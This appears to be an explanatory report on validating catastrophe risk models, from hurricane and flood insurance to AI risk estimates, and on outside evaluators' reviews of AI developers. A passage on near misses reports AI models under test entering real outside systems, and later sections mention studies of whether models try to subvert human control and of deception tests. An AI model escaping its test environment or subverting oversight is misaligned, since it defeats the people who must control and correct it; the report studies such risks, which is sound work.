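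If the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%, the probability of three years without one is 97%. If the yearly chance is 10%, that probability is 73%. Three years without a catastrophe therefore favour the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.33, although the estimates differ tenfold. Reaching a ratio of 10 would take about 24 such years. A single year with a catastrophe would favour the higher estimate by a ratio of 10, but Jackson and colleagues point out that people build risk models to avoid waiting for such an event.

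Hurricanes have a much longer record, but that record is still an imprecise test, as RMS's *Principles of Model Validation* (2012) illustrates. RMS estimated what each American hurricane since 1900 would cost insurers if it happened again. The average annual loss ranged from $4.1 billion to $20.3 billion, depending on which thirty years RMS chose. The average over all 110 years was $11.5 billion, compared with $13.1 billion in RMS's model. RMS then drew many 110-year periods from the model's simulated losses and found that, even if the model were exactly right, a 110-year average would have only a 50% chance of falling between $11 billion and $15 billion.

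RMS concluded that its model was consistent with history. But the historical losses were not fully independent of the model, because RMS had used the model to reconstruct them.

All four commercial models submitted to Florida at the time gave average losses 22% to 30% higher than their vendors' reconstructions of past losses. RMS explained that most samples from a very skewed distribution have averages below the true mean, because they contain too few of the largest losses. That is correct, but RMS could have given the same explanation if all four models really were 25% too high.

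### Flood models and 47 years of claims

Dusseau and colleagues compared flood models with the federal flood programme's claims from 1978 to 2024, adjusted for inflation and changes in the number of policies. The claims averaged $1.74 a year per $1,000 of cover, and the average of three vendors' models was $1.80, less than 4% higher.

That agreement depends on two choices. Dusseau and colleagues left out modelled losses beyond the 150-year loss, and they used the programme's whole history.

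| | Claims 1978–2024: $1.74 | Claims 2000–2024: $2.37 |
|---|---|---|
| Models up to the 150-year loss: $1.80 | Models 3% higher | Models 24% lower |
| Models with all losses: $2.63 | Models 51% higher | Models 11% higher |

They chose the cut because they estimated that the worst year in the claims record was a 152-year event. This makes the comparison fair, since a record without a 500-year flood cannot test what a model predicts for one. But the cut excludes almost a third of the modelled losses from the test. The worst year also has more influence on the claims average than on the models' average, because it is one of 47 years in the record but a 1-in-152-year event in the models. If the models were right, the claims average should therefore be somewhat higher than the models' average after the cut, but it was slightly lower.

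Dusseau and colleagues presented the period since 2000 as a check on their main result. Losses had been fairly stable until Hurricane Katrina in 2005, so a shorter period gives Katrina more weight. But they also said the long-run figure must be an underestimate, because their adjustment cannot add claims for places that had no insured property when they flooded. Climate change is another reason to prefer recent years. New flood defences bias the long-run figure upward, because some old floods would do less damage today.

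Chance variation makes all four comparisons uncertain. Dusseau and colleagues put the standard deviation of two of the models at about $5.4 billion. If that describes yearly losses, a 47-year average has a standard error of about $0.8 billion. The models without the cut averaged $3.24 billion a year, only about 1.2 standard errors above the $2.27 billion average for claims. Even the 51% gap is therefore weak evidence against the models.

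The vendors may have calibrated their models on the same claims, as with Florida's tests against past losses. *A Sharper View of U.S. Tropical Cyclone Risk* (Borman and O'Donnell, 2026) lists the flood programme's claims since 1978 among the data behind Verisk's new hurricane model.

### Testing one component at a time

A single storm can provide many wind readings and thousands of damaged houses to test a model against, whereas a year of hurricanes provides only one figure for total losses. A modeller can compare the model's winds with the readings, then apply its damage curves to the measured winds and compare the predicted losses with claims. RMS gave more weight to tests of components and of individual insurers' claims than to tests of industry totals. For example, it compared how quickly its simulated storms weakened over land with records of past storms.

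Component tests can also identify which part of a model is wrong. According to Borman and O'Donnell, traditional models put a hurricane's strongest winds to the right of its track, which is correct about 85% of the time. When Hurricane Milton struck Florida in 2024, its strongest winds were on the left. Comparing total losses would not have revealed the models' error, because winds in the wrong place can still produce a plausible total. Verisk's June 2026 model can represent storms like Milton.

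The university researchers who built the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model developed its main components separately, so that an error in one would not hide an error in another. Tian, Ha and colleagues then tested the whole model on 66 pairs of insurer and hurricane, as they describe in *A Scalable and Automatic Validation Process for Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model*. The model's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports a correlation of 0.965 between modelled and actual losses and no statistically significant difference between their averages.

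These results are encouraging but less conclusive than they look. The 66 combinations came from nine hurricanes, eight of them in 2004 and 2005, so they are far from independent tests. A correlation can also be high when the modelled losses are wrong, since doubling every modelled loss would leave it unchanged. The researchers also reported a measure that penalises such errors, and it was slightly lower, at 0.916. The significance test has 75 degrees of freedom, which would require 76 combinations, not 66. Like AIR's estimate for Andrew, these results do not test estimates of how often hurricanes occur.

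Testing storm frequencies requires more judgement. In south-east Florida, Category 4 hurricanes have made landfall more often than Category 2 or 3 hurricanes, although theory suggests that stronger storms should be rarer. RMS found a possible physical explanation in the local sea depth and nearby islands, and built the pattern into its model. AIR left the pattern out of its model. RMS's model fits the record better, but the pattern could be due to chance in the past century's storms.

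Counting events can be more informative than adding up losses. Dusseau and colleagues also examined First Street, a company that supplies flood-risk figures to property websites. Its model implied that 1.09% of properties flood each year, compared with 0.79% in the claims data. Including floods rarer than the 150-year event raised First Street's figure only to 1.14%, so leaving them out made little difference. Insured homes are concentrated in floodplains and should flood more often than other homes, so Dusseau and colleagues concluded that First Street's estimate was too high. That conclusion depends on their adjustment for the changing number of policies. Without the adjustment, the claims rate is 1.18%, which is higher than First Street's.

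### Beating a simple benchmark

A forecast can be right most of the time and still be useless. *Catastrophe Models* (Pielke, 2005) describes a scientist in the late 1800s who predicted whether tornadoes would occur on a given day and was right 96% of the time. Predicting "no tornadoes" every day would have been right 98.5% of the time.

Forecasters call a method skilful if it does better than a simple benchmark. One way to measure this is

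skill = 1 − (model's error ÷ benchmark's error)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one worse than the benchmark scores below 0. RMS's expert panel forecast 10.5 landfalls, against a long-run average of 8.5, but only four hurricanes made landfall, so the panel's forecast scores −0.44 with that average as the benchmark.

Pielke proposed a public benchmark for catastrophe models, based on past losses adjusted for growth in population and property. For example, the 1926 Miami hurricane caused $105 million of damage in a city of about 100,000 people. Pielke and colleagues later multiplied that figure by 1,495 to estimate that the same storm would have cost $157 billion in 2005. RMS pointed out that any error in the original figure grows by the same factor.

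Another reason to fix the benchmark in advance is that its definition can reverse the result. Pielke and colleagues estimated average hurricane losses of about $10 billion a year at 2005 values. RMS's model estimated $13.1 billion for 2011, which was 31% higher. RMS argued that six more years of growth would raise the benchmark to about $15 billion, putting the model 13% below it. But the benchmark includes uninsured damage and the model does not. If insurers pay about half of the total, a rule of thumb that RMS attributes to Pielke, the benchmark falls to $7.5 billion and the model is 75% higher.

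### Hurricane Milton

Hurricane Milton made landfall on Florida's west coast on 9 October 2024 as a Category 3 storm. Four vendors estimated the industry's insured losses within about a week (Jergler, 2024, in *CoreLogic*; Moody's RMS, 2024; Claims Journal, *Moody's Says Insured Losses for Helene and Milton to Hit $35B-Plus*, 2024; Verisk, 2024). The table compares their estimates with a later figure from Property Claim Services (PCS), a Verisk business that tracks industry losses. Insurance Insider ILS reported that PCS had settled on $17.1 billion by June 2025.

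| Vendor | Estimate ($ billion) | Compared with $17.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| CoreLogic (now Cotality) | 17 to 28 | Just inside the range |
| Moody's RMS | 22 to 36, best estimate 26 | Best estimate 52% higher |
| Karen Clark & Company | About 36 | 111% higher |
| Verisk | 30 to 50 | Low end 75% higher |

Carrier Management (2024) noted that the vendors differed in how their loss estimates treated federal flood insurance, boats, power cuts and price rises after the storm. These differences might explain some of the gaps between their estimates, but probably not an estimate twice the PCS figure.

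The "actual" loss is uncertain too. PCS's first figure for Hurricane Milton was $5 billion, and *PCS Milton loss estimate rises 15% to $17.2bn* (Singh, 2025) reports that it had more than tripled by January 2025. In December 2025, when insurers had closed 92% of claims, the Florida Office of Insurance Regulation's *OIR Hurricane Milton Information* gave a total of $5.6 billion, a third of the PCS figure. PCS extrapolates from a sample of insurers, while the regulator adds up unaudited reports from all the insurers it requires to respond. RMS found similar discrepancies for the Florida storms of 2004 and 2005, where the regulator's totals for residential losses ranged from 70% below PCS's to 59% above.

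Milton's losses were low compared with the vendors' estimates on either measure, which is unusual. Actuarial Post's *Performance of industry loss estimates under the microscope* reports that the reinsurance broker JLT Re found early estimates tended to be too low, except for the 2017 hurricanes. The models did relatively well on wind storms with moderate losses, and worse when much of the damage came from causes other than wind.

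Verisk's *Hurricane Ian* (2022) estimated losses of $42 billion to $57 billion, including those in South Carolina. About 18 months after the storm, Florida's regulator had counted $21.3 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Claims from Hurricane Milton Continue to Rise in Florida* (2024). The low end of Verisk's range was therefore about twice the regulator's total for Ian, compared with more than five times for Milton. Even if the regulator's totals leave out many losses, this suggests that Verisk's estimate was less accurate for Milton than for Ian.

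RMS, a model vendor, warned users against judging a model by estimates made within days of a storm, because analysts at that point have to guess the storm's winds and which properties it hit. The argument is sound, though it also serves RMS's interests. Rerunning the same version of the model with the measured winds would better test its damage curves.

### Testing parts of an AI risk model

The most practical tests of AI risk models are also tests of components. Developers and outside evaluators already run "uplift studies", the kind of trial with novices that Jackson and colleagues suggested. Modellers should compare a study's results with a risk model's estimates before adding those results to the model, because a model that already includes a result will naturally match it.

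Suppose 100 novices attempt one stage of an attack without AI and 20 succeed, while 35 of another 100 succeed with AI. The increase is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 27 points. The result is strong evidence against a risk model that assumed AI would raise the success rate from 20% to 60%, but is consistent with one that assumed a rise to 30%. A trial like this could take weeks, while collecting an equally informative record of catastrophes would take decades. But volunteers may be less skilled or persistent than real attackers, and success at one stage doesn't show that the whole attack would work.

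Records of real attacks can test other factors. If a risk model predicts 1,000 attempts a year and a 2% success rate, there should be about 20 successful attacks, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 30. Fifty successes would mean at least one of the two factors was wrong. To find out which, a reviewer would also need to count failed attempts, which victims may not notice or report. If records included every success but only half of the failures, a true success rate of 2% would appear to be 3.9%.

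A risk model should also have to beat a benchmark. Suppose there were 800 successful attacks two years ago and 1,000 last year, and a risk model predicts 1,600 this year because of AI. If the actual number is 1,200, the model correctly predicted an increase but was off by 400. A forecast of no change would have been off by 200, and a forecast of another 25% rise would have been off by 50. The model would have no skill against either benchmark.

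Passing such tests would make the tested factors more credible, but not the model's choice of scenarios or how it combines the factors. Estimates of the risk of losing control over AI are harder to test this way because modellers do not agree on the stages involved, whereas they largely agree on the stages of a cyberattack.

### Near misses

In 2026 several developers reported that AI models under test had entered real outside systems. Such an incident is a near miss if an early step towards serious harm happened but the later steps did not. Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they can show sooner which risk estimates are more accurate.

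Suppose one risk model predicts such an incident in one of every 10,000 test runs, and another predicts one in every 1,000. If a developer records three incidents in 5,000 comparable runs, that result is about 11 times as likely under the second model as under the first. This is stronger evidence than the 24 quiet years in the earlier example.

This calculation requires both the number of runs and the number of incidents, a fixed definition of an incident, and equal effort to find incidents in every run. Otherwise, a developer that monitors its systems carefully could appear more dangerous than one that does not. To improve reporting, participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested legal protection for people who report risks, and a neutral body to collect reports, as NASA does through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

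Even a complete count would test only part of the estimate:

yearly rate of catastrophes = yearly rate of near misses × probability that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

Ten near misses a year would mean one catastrophe every ten years on average if 1% of them escalate, or one every thousand years if 0.01% do. People can reasonably disagree about that percentage, because some may see an incident that stopped early as evidence that safeguards work, while others may think it stopped by luck. Investigators can help by establishing what stopped each incident and whether the same thing would stop a more capable system. They should also separate incidents that could happen to ordinary users from those that depended on a mistake in the test set-up.

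### When the risk changes during the test

All these tests assume that the past resembles the period the estimate covers. Hurricane modellers have to adjust for new buildings and a changing climate, but AI systems can change substantially within months. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of catastrophe rose from 0.1% to 1% and then to 10% over three years. On that view, the probability of three years without a catastrophe is 89%, compared with 97% if the chance was 1% throughout. The likelihood ratio is only 1.09, so three such years provide almost no evidence against the forecaster's current estimate of 10%. An uplift trial can likewise become outdated when a developer releases a better system.

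Attackers also change their methods and defenders fix weaknesses, sometimes during a single attack. Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models describe only one attack against one set of defences. They recommend recording the evidence for each assumption in a risk model, so that its maintainers can see which assumptions a new attack or a new AI system has undermined. Each test result should also include a date and the name of the system tested.

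A forecast can prompt action that makes it look wrong. Suppose an evaluator estimates a 10% chance of a serious incident next year, the developer responds by adding safeguards that reduce it to 1%, and nothing happens. The forecast may look alarmist, although it was useful and was accurate when the evaluator made it. But a forecaster whose estimate was wrong from the start could also claim that the warning had worked.

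Forecasters can reduce this problem by publishing conditional estimates, such as a 10% chance of the event within a year with the present safeguards and a 1% chance with specified new ones. After the year ends, reviewers would score only the estimate whose conditions applied. They would also need separate evidence that the safeguards had the predicted effect, because a year without the event is likely under both estimates.

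Insurers can test whether protections reduce damage by comparing protected and unprotected houses after the same hurricane. A safeguard on an AI system often applies to every user at once, which leaves no unprotected group to compare. Developers could instead keep a version without the safeguard in a secure test environment and measure how often the same attacks succeed against each version.

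## Preventing users from choosing the convenient model

Past events rarely show which catastrophe model is right, so an insurer can usually choose among several defensible ones. An insurer that needs a regulator's permission to raise prices has a reason to choose the model that predicts the highest losses.

### Price caps and the highest estimate

Heitfield analysed this incentive with a simple economic model. Several insurers sell the same policy, and because customers find switching costly, each insurer has some freedom to set its price. Nobody knows the true chance of a claim, and the available catastrophe models give a range of answers. Each insurer submits one catastrophe model, and the regulator uses one of two rules to set a maximum price:

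cap = (1 + permitted markup) × insurer's submitted estimate

cap = (1 + permitted markup) × regulator's own estimate

The cap is binding if it is below the price that insurers would otherwise charge.

In the invented ZIP code, the seven models' estimates of the loss cost range from $2 to $6 per $1,000, or $800 to $2,400 a year for a $400,000 house. Suppose insurers would charge $4,000 without a cap, and the regulator permits a 25% markup on the modeled loss cost. If the regulator accepts whichever model an insurer submits, every insurer submits the one with the highest estimate and charges $3,000. If the vendor then raises that model's estimate to $7, the price rises to $3,500, even if no insurer believes the new figure. If the regulator instead uses its own estimate of $4, the price is $2,000 regardless of the highest model's estimate.

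Disagreement can also raise prices without any such selection. Insurers may be averse to ambiguity, meaning they prefer risks with known odds to risks with unknown odds. Heitfield assumes that an averse insurer sets its price as if the highest estimate were right. The table shows how a rise in that estimate affects the price in each case.

| Regulation | Insurers not averse to ambiguity | Insurers averse to ambiguity |
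|---|---|---|
| No cap, or a cap that isn't binding | No effect | Price rises |
| Binding cap based on the regulator's model | No effect | No effect |
| Binding cap based on insurers' models | Price rises | Price rises |

The second row doesn't show that the regulator's price is right. If the true expected loss in the example is $2,400, insurers will lose money on average under a cap of $2,000. Heitfield's theory assumes a fixed number of insurers, but real insurers could stop selling policies.

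### Evidence from Florida premiums

Heitfield then used average premiums in 560 Florida ZIP codes in 2019 and 2021 to test whether homeowners pay more where the hurricane models' loss estimates differ more. The analysis controlled for house prices, income, population density and the models' average loss estimate. To account for differences between places that are hard to measure, Heitfield compared each ZIP code with itself across the two years. This was possible because vendors had revised their models in between, which changed how much the estimates differed.

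In the comparison over time, a 1% increase in the coefficient of variation went with a 0.142% increase in premiums, an elasticity of 0.142. A second estimate, which also used differences between ZIP codes, was 0.262 in the paper's tables but 0.24 in its text. In the median ZIP code in 2021, a 10% fall in disagreement would save a homeowner about $50 a year on the first estimate and $90 on the second. The $90 matches the figure in the tables, since 0.24 would give about $82.

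Heitfield considers both estimates defensible. The lower one is safer to rely on because permanent differences between places cannot explain it, though other local changes between 2019 and 2021 could. Disagreement between models can also grow because the lowest model's output falls, which would not help an insurer that wants a higher price. But Heitfield found similar results using the gap between the highest output and the median, as we would expect under either explanation.

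The data cannot separate selection from ambiguity aversion, because insurers with and without this aversion behave identically when caps are binding. Heitfield cites some outside evidence for each explanation. In one survey, actuaries recommended higher premiums when they had conflicting estimates of a risk. Other research found that firms, including Florida insurers, could benefit by choosing the most optimistic of several credit ratings. A third possibility is that insurers with cruder models charge more because they fear attracting the riskiest customers. Researchers have found this in California's wildfire market.

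The premium data are averages across insurers and do not show which model each one submitted. Rate filings could provide a more direct test by showing whether insurers tend to switch to models whose estimates have just risen. Regulators can restrict the choice of model if the cause is selection, but they can do little except encourage better models if it is aversion to ambiguity.

### Rules on adjusting and averaging

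Florida bars insurers from adjusting an accepted model, so they cannot alter its assumptions to get a higher figure, but they can still choose among accepted models. The ban once made a moderate choice harder to defend. In 2008 State Farm Florida requested an average increase of 47%, based on the mean of three accepted models. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Fla Nixing State Farm Rate Hike* (2008), regulators questioned whether the mean was in effect a fourth, unapproved model. State Farm replied that averaging was fairer than using the highest result. The regulator announced that it would reject the increase for 23 reasons, two of which concerned the modelling. In 2023 the legislature allowed averages of two or more accepted models, according to a Florida Senate summary.

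The rule that an insurer must use the same average throughout the state prevents it from using whichever model is highest in each region. Suppose model A gives loss costs of $6 on the coast and $1 inland, while model B gives $4 and $2. If half the insured value is in each region, A's statewide average is $3.50 and B's is $3. An insurer that could use A on the coast and B inland would get an average of $4, which is higher than either model's. The rule still allows an insurer to use A everywhere this year and B everywhere next year if B has become higher. A regulator could prevent this by requiring insurers to keep the same models and weights for several years unless they can justify a change.

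Heitfield suggests regulators could also require a blend of models. In the ZIP code with seven models, raising the highest loss cost from $6 to $7 would then raise the mean by only $0.14, and the permitted price for the $400,000 house would rise by about $71 instead of $500. But an insurer that had paid for a more accurate model could not base its prices on that model alone, so insurers would have less reason to buy better models.

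### Florida's public hurricane model

Florida also gave its regulator a model of its own, the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model (FPHLM). The legislature authorised it in 2000, and Florida International University led the team that built it. OPPAGA, the legislature's research office, explained in a 2011 report on the model's funding that private vendors did not fully disclose their assumptions, which made it hard for the regulator to judge rates based on their models.

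It cost $2.7 million to develop, compared with a reported $6 million to $10 million for a private model, according to Insurance Journal's *Fla. Public Hurricane Model Data Available Online* (2006). The state still pays most of the running costs. In the 2010–11 financial year, the regulator gave the university $588,409, while 12 private insurers paid $129,338 in fees that covered only the cost of serving them. The Florida Office of Insurance Regulation's *2025 Legislative Summary* (2025) lists about $2.27 million for the model in 2025–26.

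Unlike vendors, the modellers also have a legal right to insurers' data. Florida Statutes' *Public hurricane loss projection model; reporting of data by insurers* requires home insurers to provide claims and details of the property they insure within 30 days of a written request.

When an insurer submits a rate filing, the regulator has the university run the insurer's policies through the public model. The university checks the policy data for anomalies, and the regulator's staff compare the resulting loss estimate with the one from the insurer's chosen model. The regulator requested 62 such analyses in 2010–11. According to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025), the regulator also uses the model to test whether insurers could survive a major hurricane, and compares the model's estimates with actual losses after storms.

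The public model is a benchmark, but an insurer can justify a higher estimate with another accepted model, so Florida's system is somewhere between the second and third rows of Heitfield's table. By 2019, the regulator had been using the public model for more than a decade, yet premiums were still higher where models disagreed more. Under Heitfield's theory, this pattern would not appear if binding caps depended on the public model alone.

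One criticism of the public model is that it costs public money and few insurers use it. The number of private users fell from 21 to 12 in a year, and OPPAGA calculated that ending state funding would save nearly $600,000 a year. Officials in some other states said they managed without a public model by requesting more information from insurers and vendors. But the university said it might have to shut the model down without state funding, which would leave Florida's regulator more dependent on the models insurers chose.

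Parts of the model are also old. The modellers had not used any damage observations from after 2004 to validate their predictions for building interiors and utilities, and they estimated repair costs from 2008 data. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's Professional Team reviewed the model in May 2025 and still found that it met the standard on the age of its data. A Senate bill, *SB 114* (2025), would have moved the model to Florida State University and required it to match the functions of other accepted models, but it died in the House in June.

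Despite its name, the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model (FPHLM) is only partly public. Its team publishes the equations and assumptions but withholds the source code, saying this protects the code's integrity. Outside scientists can dispute the assumptions but cannot check the code for errors, so the Professional Team does this.

Single storms provide only weak evidence of the model's accuracy. Insurance Journal reported that the model estimated losses from Hurricane Wilma in 2005 at $7 billion, close to the actual $6.9 billion, while private models' estimates ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. But this was a trial run, and the model did not begin operating until March 2006, so the modellers may already have known roughly what Wilma had cost.

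The university is independent of the insurance industry, but the regulator owns the model and the legislature funds it, and both may face pressure to keep premiums low. The public model's estimate of statewide losses was the third highest of six models in 2025. This is some evidence that it isn't biased downwards, though the other models' estimates could all be too high or too low.

### Why AI developers may prefer low estimates

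AI developers usually have the opposite incentive from an insurer seeking a higher price. If a regulator allows the release of an AI system only when its estimated risk is below a limit, the developer gains from the lowest estimate it can defend, much as a firm gains from choosing the most optimistic credit rating. However, a company that sells safety services or AI insurance may gain from a high estimate. This could affect Carpenter and colleagues' proposal to have underwriters price AI scenarios, if the underwriters also hope to sell the insurance.

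Choosing among estimates can mislead a regulator even if every estimate is honest. Suppose the limit on the yearly chance of some harm is 0.5%, and the true chance is 1%. Five outside evaluators make independent estimates that are too high as often as they are too low, with a typical error of a factor of three. The logarithms of their estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of the logarithm of three.

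| Estimate the regulator uses | Chance that the system passes |
|---|---|
| One, from an evaluator chosen in advance | 26% |
| Lowest of the five | 78% |
| Median of the five | 12% |

Submitting only the lowest estimate triples the developer's chance of passing. If the evaluators all made the same errors, neither the developer's choice among them nor the regulator's use of the median would make a difference.

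One protection is to have the developer commit to a method before testing a system. The developer would name the AI risk model, the experts or how it will choose them, and the rule for combining their answers. If a test revealed an unexpected capability, the developer could change the method but would have to publish the results under both the old and new methods. If the developer made a new commitment for each system, it could learn from earlier systems which method gives low risk estimates and choose that one. The regulator should therefore approve one method and apply it to several systems in succession.

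Publishing every estimate that a developer commissions would also show whether it cites only the convenient ones. The evaluator should register each assignment before starting, so that the developer cannot drop an unwelcome result unnoticed. Insurers and campaign groups that cite estimates to regulators should follow the same rules. A developer might respond by commissioning fewer estimates or doing the work informally in-house, where a register is hard to enforce. It could also commission many estimates from evaluators known for low numbers, which would make even the median too low. Publication works best if someone other than the developer chooses at least some of the evaluators.

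### A public AI risk model

A public body could run an AI risk model and compare its estimates with those of developers. It would need legal access to test results and incident records, much as the Florida modellers have access to claims, and staff to check for missing or cherry-picked data. If the regulator based its decisions on the public estimate, a developer would gain nothing by looking for a lower estimate elsewhere. A public estimate would also help a regulator that could not afford to commission its own analysis of every system.

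Such a model would be harder to build than Florida's because there are far fewer losses to calibrate it against. It could start with ransomware, for which past attacks provide a baseline, but a public model of losing control over AI would consist mostly of its builders' judgements. It would also need updating more often. Florida's modellers have not changed their damage calculations for homes since the version they submitted under the 2017 standards, but an AI risk model could be out of date within months.

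A single official model could also lead the regulator to make the same mistake in every decision. Suppose any risk model has a 10% chance of missing a certain route to catastrophe, and five developers each have a system that could cause one by that route. If the regulator uses one official model for all of them, it has a 10% chance of approving all five systems. If each developer uses a different model, and the models' mistakes are independent, the chance of approving all five falls to 1 in 100,000, but the chance of approving at least one rises from 10% to 41%. The shared model is therefore safer in this example if one dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

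The example leaves out the main advantage of having several models, which is that people can compare them. If one model includes a route that another misses, reviewers can correct the second model before anyone relies on it. Developers could also learn what a single official model measures and design their systems to score well on it without making them safer.

Florida avoids relying entirely on its public model by accepting private ones too. The commission reviews the public model under the same standards as the others, and the law lets the regulator use it only until the commission finds it inaccurate or unreliable. An AI regulator could base its decisions on a public model, publish rival estimates alongside it, and investigate whenever a credible rival estimated a much higher risk. Developers would then gain nothing from a low rival estimate. Because a high estimate could delay a release,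 the regulator would have to examine the reasons for it and ask who paid for it.

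## Outside review of AI developers' risk estimates

AI has no counterpart to Florida's commission or its public hurricane model. At the end of 2026, outside evaluators do much of the detailed checking of developers' risk claims, and they work by agreement with the companies they examine.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that has reviewed several risk reports by the AI developer Anthropic. One section of those reports covers automated AI research. If AI systems do much of the work of developing new ones, AI capabilities could grow faster than people can test them or add safeguards.

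Anthropic's February 2026 report concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe by this route. In May, METR (2026) judged the conclusion separately from the argument for it. METR thought the conclusion was probably right because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the summary counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic's report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it fully automated it.

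METR had much more access when it examined the same subject. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They saw training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the METR staff did not ask to try the unreleased models.

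Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence came from an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
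| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies give a wider range, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well. The same kind of model uncertainty makes hurricane vendors' estimates differ, and a single analysis would not have shown it. METR gave two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

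METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the rate of progress doubled, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Overall progress may speed up less than that, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run.

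### The public and private versions of a risk report

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, though it thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

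The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty around it. A difference of 0.03 means little when METR's range two months later was 1.3 to 3.

The omission mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it by the time of the November assessment.

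METR did not check a stated probability of harm in either of its November documents. The speed of research is one input to such a probability. "Low" is a conclusion about risk, but one reader could take it to mean 1% and another 0.001%, and no later event could show who was right.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

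METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz noted that the redactions covered an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow research. That is a serious loss, because whether the acceleration continues depends on those bottlenecks.

Anthropic did not dispute the results. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company broadly agreed with the report but could not give the committee the unredacted version. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

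Anthropic had seen all of the data, so its agreement is some evidence that METR read the data correctly, but it does not replace a check by someone else. A developer can gain from a reputation for rapid progress, for example with investors, so it might not object to an estimate that was too high.

### Terms of access at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, which get less access and more limited rights to publish.

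In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access. The four agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower. The table compares two of them with Anthropic's arrangement with METR.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuing | Six weeks | Four months |
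| Subject | Anthropic's models and safety practices | OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice |
| Publication | METR's own risk assessments | One report, under Transluce's editorial control | Two reports |
| Limits | Narrow redactions | Redactions, and no results about models used only inside OpenAI | Redactions, and restrictions on using staff interviews |

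OpenAI's other two agreements are with METR and Goodfire. METR will look for harmful or unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked like contract work and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

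The ban on publishing results about internal models keeps an important part of Transluce's work from the public. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will have access to at least one such model. They will give their complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee, and it will publish which access requests OpenAI refused.

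Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. All four assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to delay. METR's assessment appeared seven days after the access ended, so Anthropic's redactions did not delay it for long.

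Critics thought OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

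Developers do not pay METR or Transluce for this work, although OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. METR relies mainly on donations and refuses them from employees of the leading AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. In its *Updates*, METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It therefore depends on developers much more for access than for money.

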